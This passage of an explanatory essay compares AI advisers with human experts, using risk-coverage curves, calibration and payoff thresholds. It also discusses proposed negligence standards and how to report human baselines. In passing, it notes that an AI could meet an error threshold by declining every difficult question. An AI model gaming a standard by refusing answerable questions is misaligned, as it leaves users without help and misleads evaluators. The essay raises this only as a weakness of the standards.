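| Pharmacists, would refer | 20 | 10 | 50% | – |
| AI, surest | 40 | 2 | 95% | 98% |
| AI, less sure | 50 | 6 | 88% | 93% |
| AI, declines | 10 | 4 | 60% | 75% |

If the target is the average expert's performance, the AI meets it. The AI answers 90 questions, while the expert answers 80, and 8.9% of the AI's answers are wrong, compared with 10% of the expert's.

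One possible target is to match the best-calibrated experts. Suppose the best-calibrated pharmacists' stated confidence is within 3 percentage points of their accuracy on average. The AI's confidence is 5.2 points too high on average, so it fails. This target encourages an adviser to be honest about doubt, but one can meet it without knowing much.

Another possible target is for the AI's curve to be at least as good as the experts' at every level of coverage. The AI fails this target too, because it makes more mistakes among its surest answers than the experts make among theirs.

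| Coverage | Pharmacists' error rate | AI's error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 2.5% | 5% |
| 80% | 10% | 8.5% |
| 100% | 18% | 12% |

**The stakes set the threshold.** If a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 9 and a referral scores zero, the AI should answer only when it is more than 90% confident. The next table shows what each choice would score.

| Questions answered | Pharmacists | AI |
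|---|---|---|
| Surest 40 only | 30 | 20 |
| Current practice (80 or 90) | 0 | 10 |
| All 100 | −80 | −20 |

The pharmacists and the AI should each answer only their surest 40 questions. The AI answers 90 because it overestimates its chance of being right on 50 questions that fall below the threshold. If the penalty for a wrong answer were only 1 point, the AI should answer all 100 questions and would score 76, while the pharmacists could score at most 64.

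Meeting the average-expert target does bring an improvement here, since the AI would score 10 and the pharmacists, as they now work, score 0. But a hospital that checked only this target would miss two better options. The AI would score 20 if it declined more often, and the pharmacists would score 30 if they did. The hospital can find these options only by comparing the curves and deciding how bad a mistake is.

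The other targets also have gaps. An AI that knows nothing can meet any threshold by declining every question, so a threshold needs to come with a measure of how useful the answers are. The curve provides one but takes a lot of testing. Testers would need about 900 answers from each side to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between error rates of 2.5% and 5% at the usual 5% significance level. Requiring the AI to be better at every level of coverage would also reject a system that was much better almost everywhere and slightly worse at one level that nobody uses.

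### Standards proposed for AI

Evans and colleagues propose comparing AI systems with one another instead of with people. They want AI systems to avoid "negligent falsehoods", which are false statements that a system should have been able to recognise as too likely to be false. They would judge what a system should have recognised by what other AI systems of the time could do. A system that can't meet this standard on a question can decline to answer. The acceptable chance of error would vary by field and fall as AI improved.

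This proposal avoids copying human faults, and it stops a company from excusing an avoidable error by saying that a doctor might have made it too. But if every AI system gives the same wrong answer, comparing them with each other may not reveal any negligence, just as comparing the tugs in the tugboat case would not have shown that they all needed radios. People who check the facts independently would have to find such errors.

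Another problem, according to Diamantis (2025) in *Reasonable AI*, is that many fields have too few AI systems to compare. He also thinks a purely human standard would be too low, because AI can and should outperform people at many tasks. He would call an AI negligent if its rate of causing injury is higher than the combined rate for all humans and AI systems doing the same thing.

Suppose humans give 90% of the advice in a field with a 10% error rate, and AI systems give the rest with a 5% error rate. The combined rate is 9.5%, so a new AI with an 8% error rate would pass. If AI systems later give 90% of the advice, the combined rate falls to 5.5%, and the same AI would fail. The standard rises automatically as good systems spread. But if courts counted only injuries from wrong answers, a company could pass by making its AI decline every difficult question, so for advisers, courts would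 also have to count the harm from not answering.

The human standard may rise as well. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) argues that the legal standard for a competent professional shifts as the profession adopts a tool. Once most pharmacists check doses with an AI that is more accurate than they are, a pharmacist who does not could be negligent. The relevant human expert would then be a person working with AI, who is harder for an AI alone to beat.

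*Acting with AI* would judge the safeguards around a system instead of its error rate. One criterion in its "Reasonable Agent Standard" for AI systems that act for their users is whether they stop for a check before steps such as spending large sums, doing something irreversible or publishing factual claims. An inspector can verify such safeguards more easily than the rate of rare errors. But a system could ask "Are you sure?" before every payment and still be badly wrong about its own reliability, so this standard doesn't replace testing.

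### Building a human baseline

A claim that an AI "matches experts" means little unless readers know who the experts were and what they had to do. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) sets out what companies should report when they test models for dangerous chemical or biological knowledge, and its rules for human baselines would suit other fields. A report should state how many people took part, what qualifications they had and how the researchers recruited them. It should describe the test conditions, give the human scores and note any important differences between the human test and the AI test. If there is no human baseline, the report should explain why and offer another reference point, such as earlier models' scores or experts' judgements.

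*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked three leading developers' reports from spring 2025 against these criteria. All three developers included some of the recommended details, but many appeared inconsistently and a few were missing from every report. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026) reviewed academic papers in which people had judged the quality of AI-written text. The review was manual for 284 papers and used a language model's help for more than 1,800 others. Many of these papers also left out important details, including who the judges were.

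To provide a baseline for abstention, experts must be free to decline questions, know the penalty for a wrong answer, and give a best guess and a probability on every question, including those they decline. Without a guess and a probability for every question, researchers can draw only part of the experts' risk-coverage curve. The sample should include typical experts as well as famous ones, and the mix of easy and hard cases should resemble the work that the AI will do.

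Researchers also have to decide what information and help the experts may use. Giving doctors and an AI only the same X-ray gives them equal information, but Alur and colleagues point out that a doctor on a ward can also examine the patient. A test limited to the X-ray shows who reads X-rays better. To test whether replacing the doctor would harm patients, researchers would have to let the doctor see the patient, order tests and ask colleagues, and let the AI use whatever it would have on the ward.
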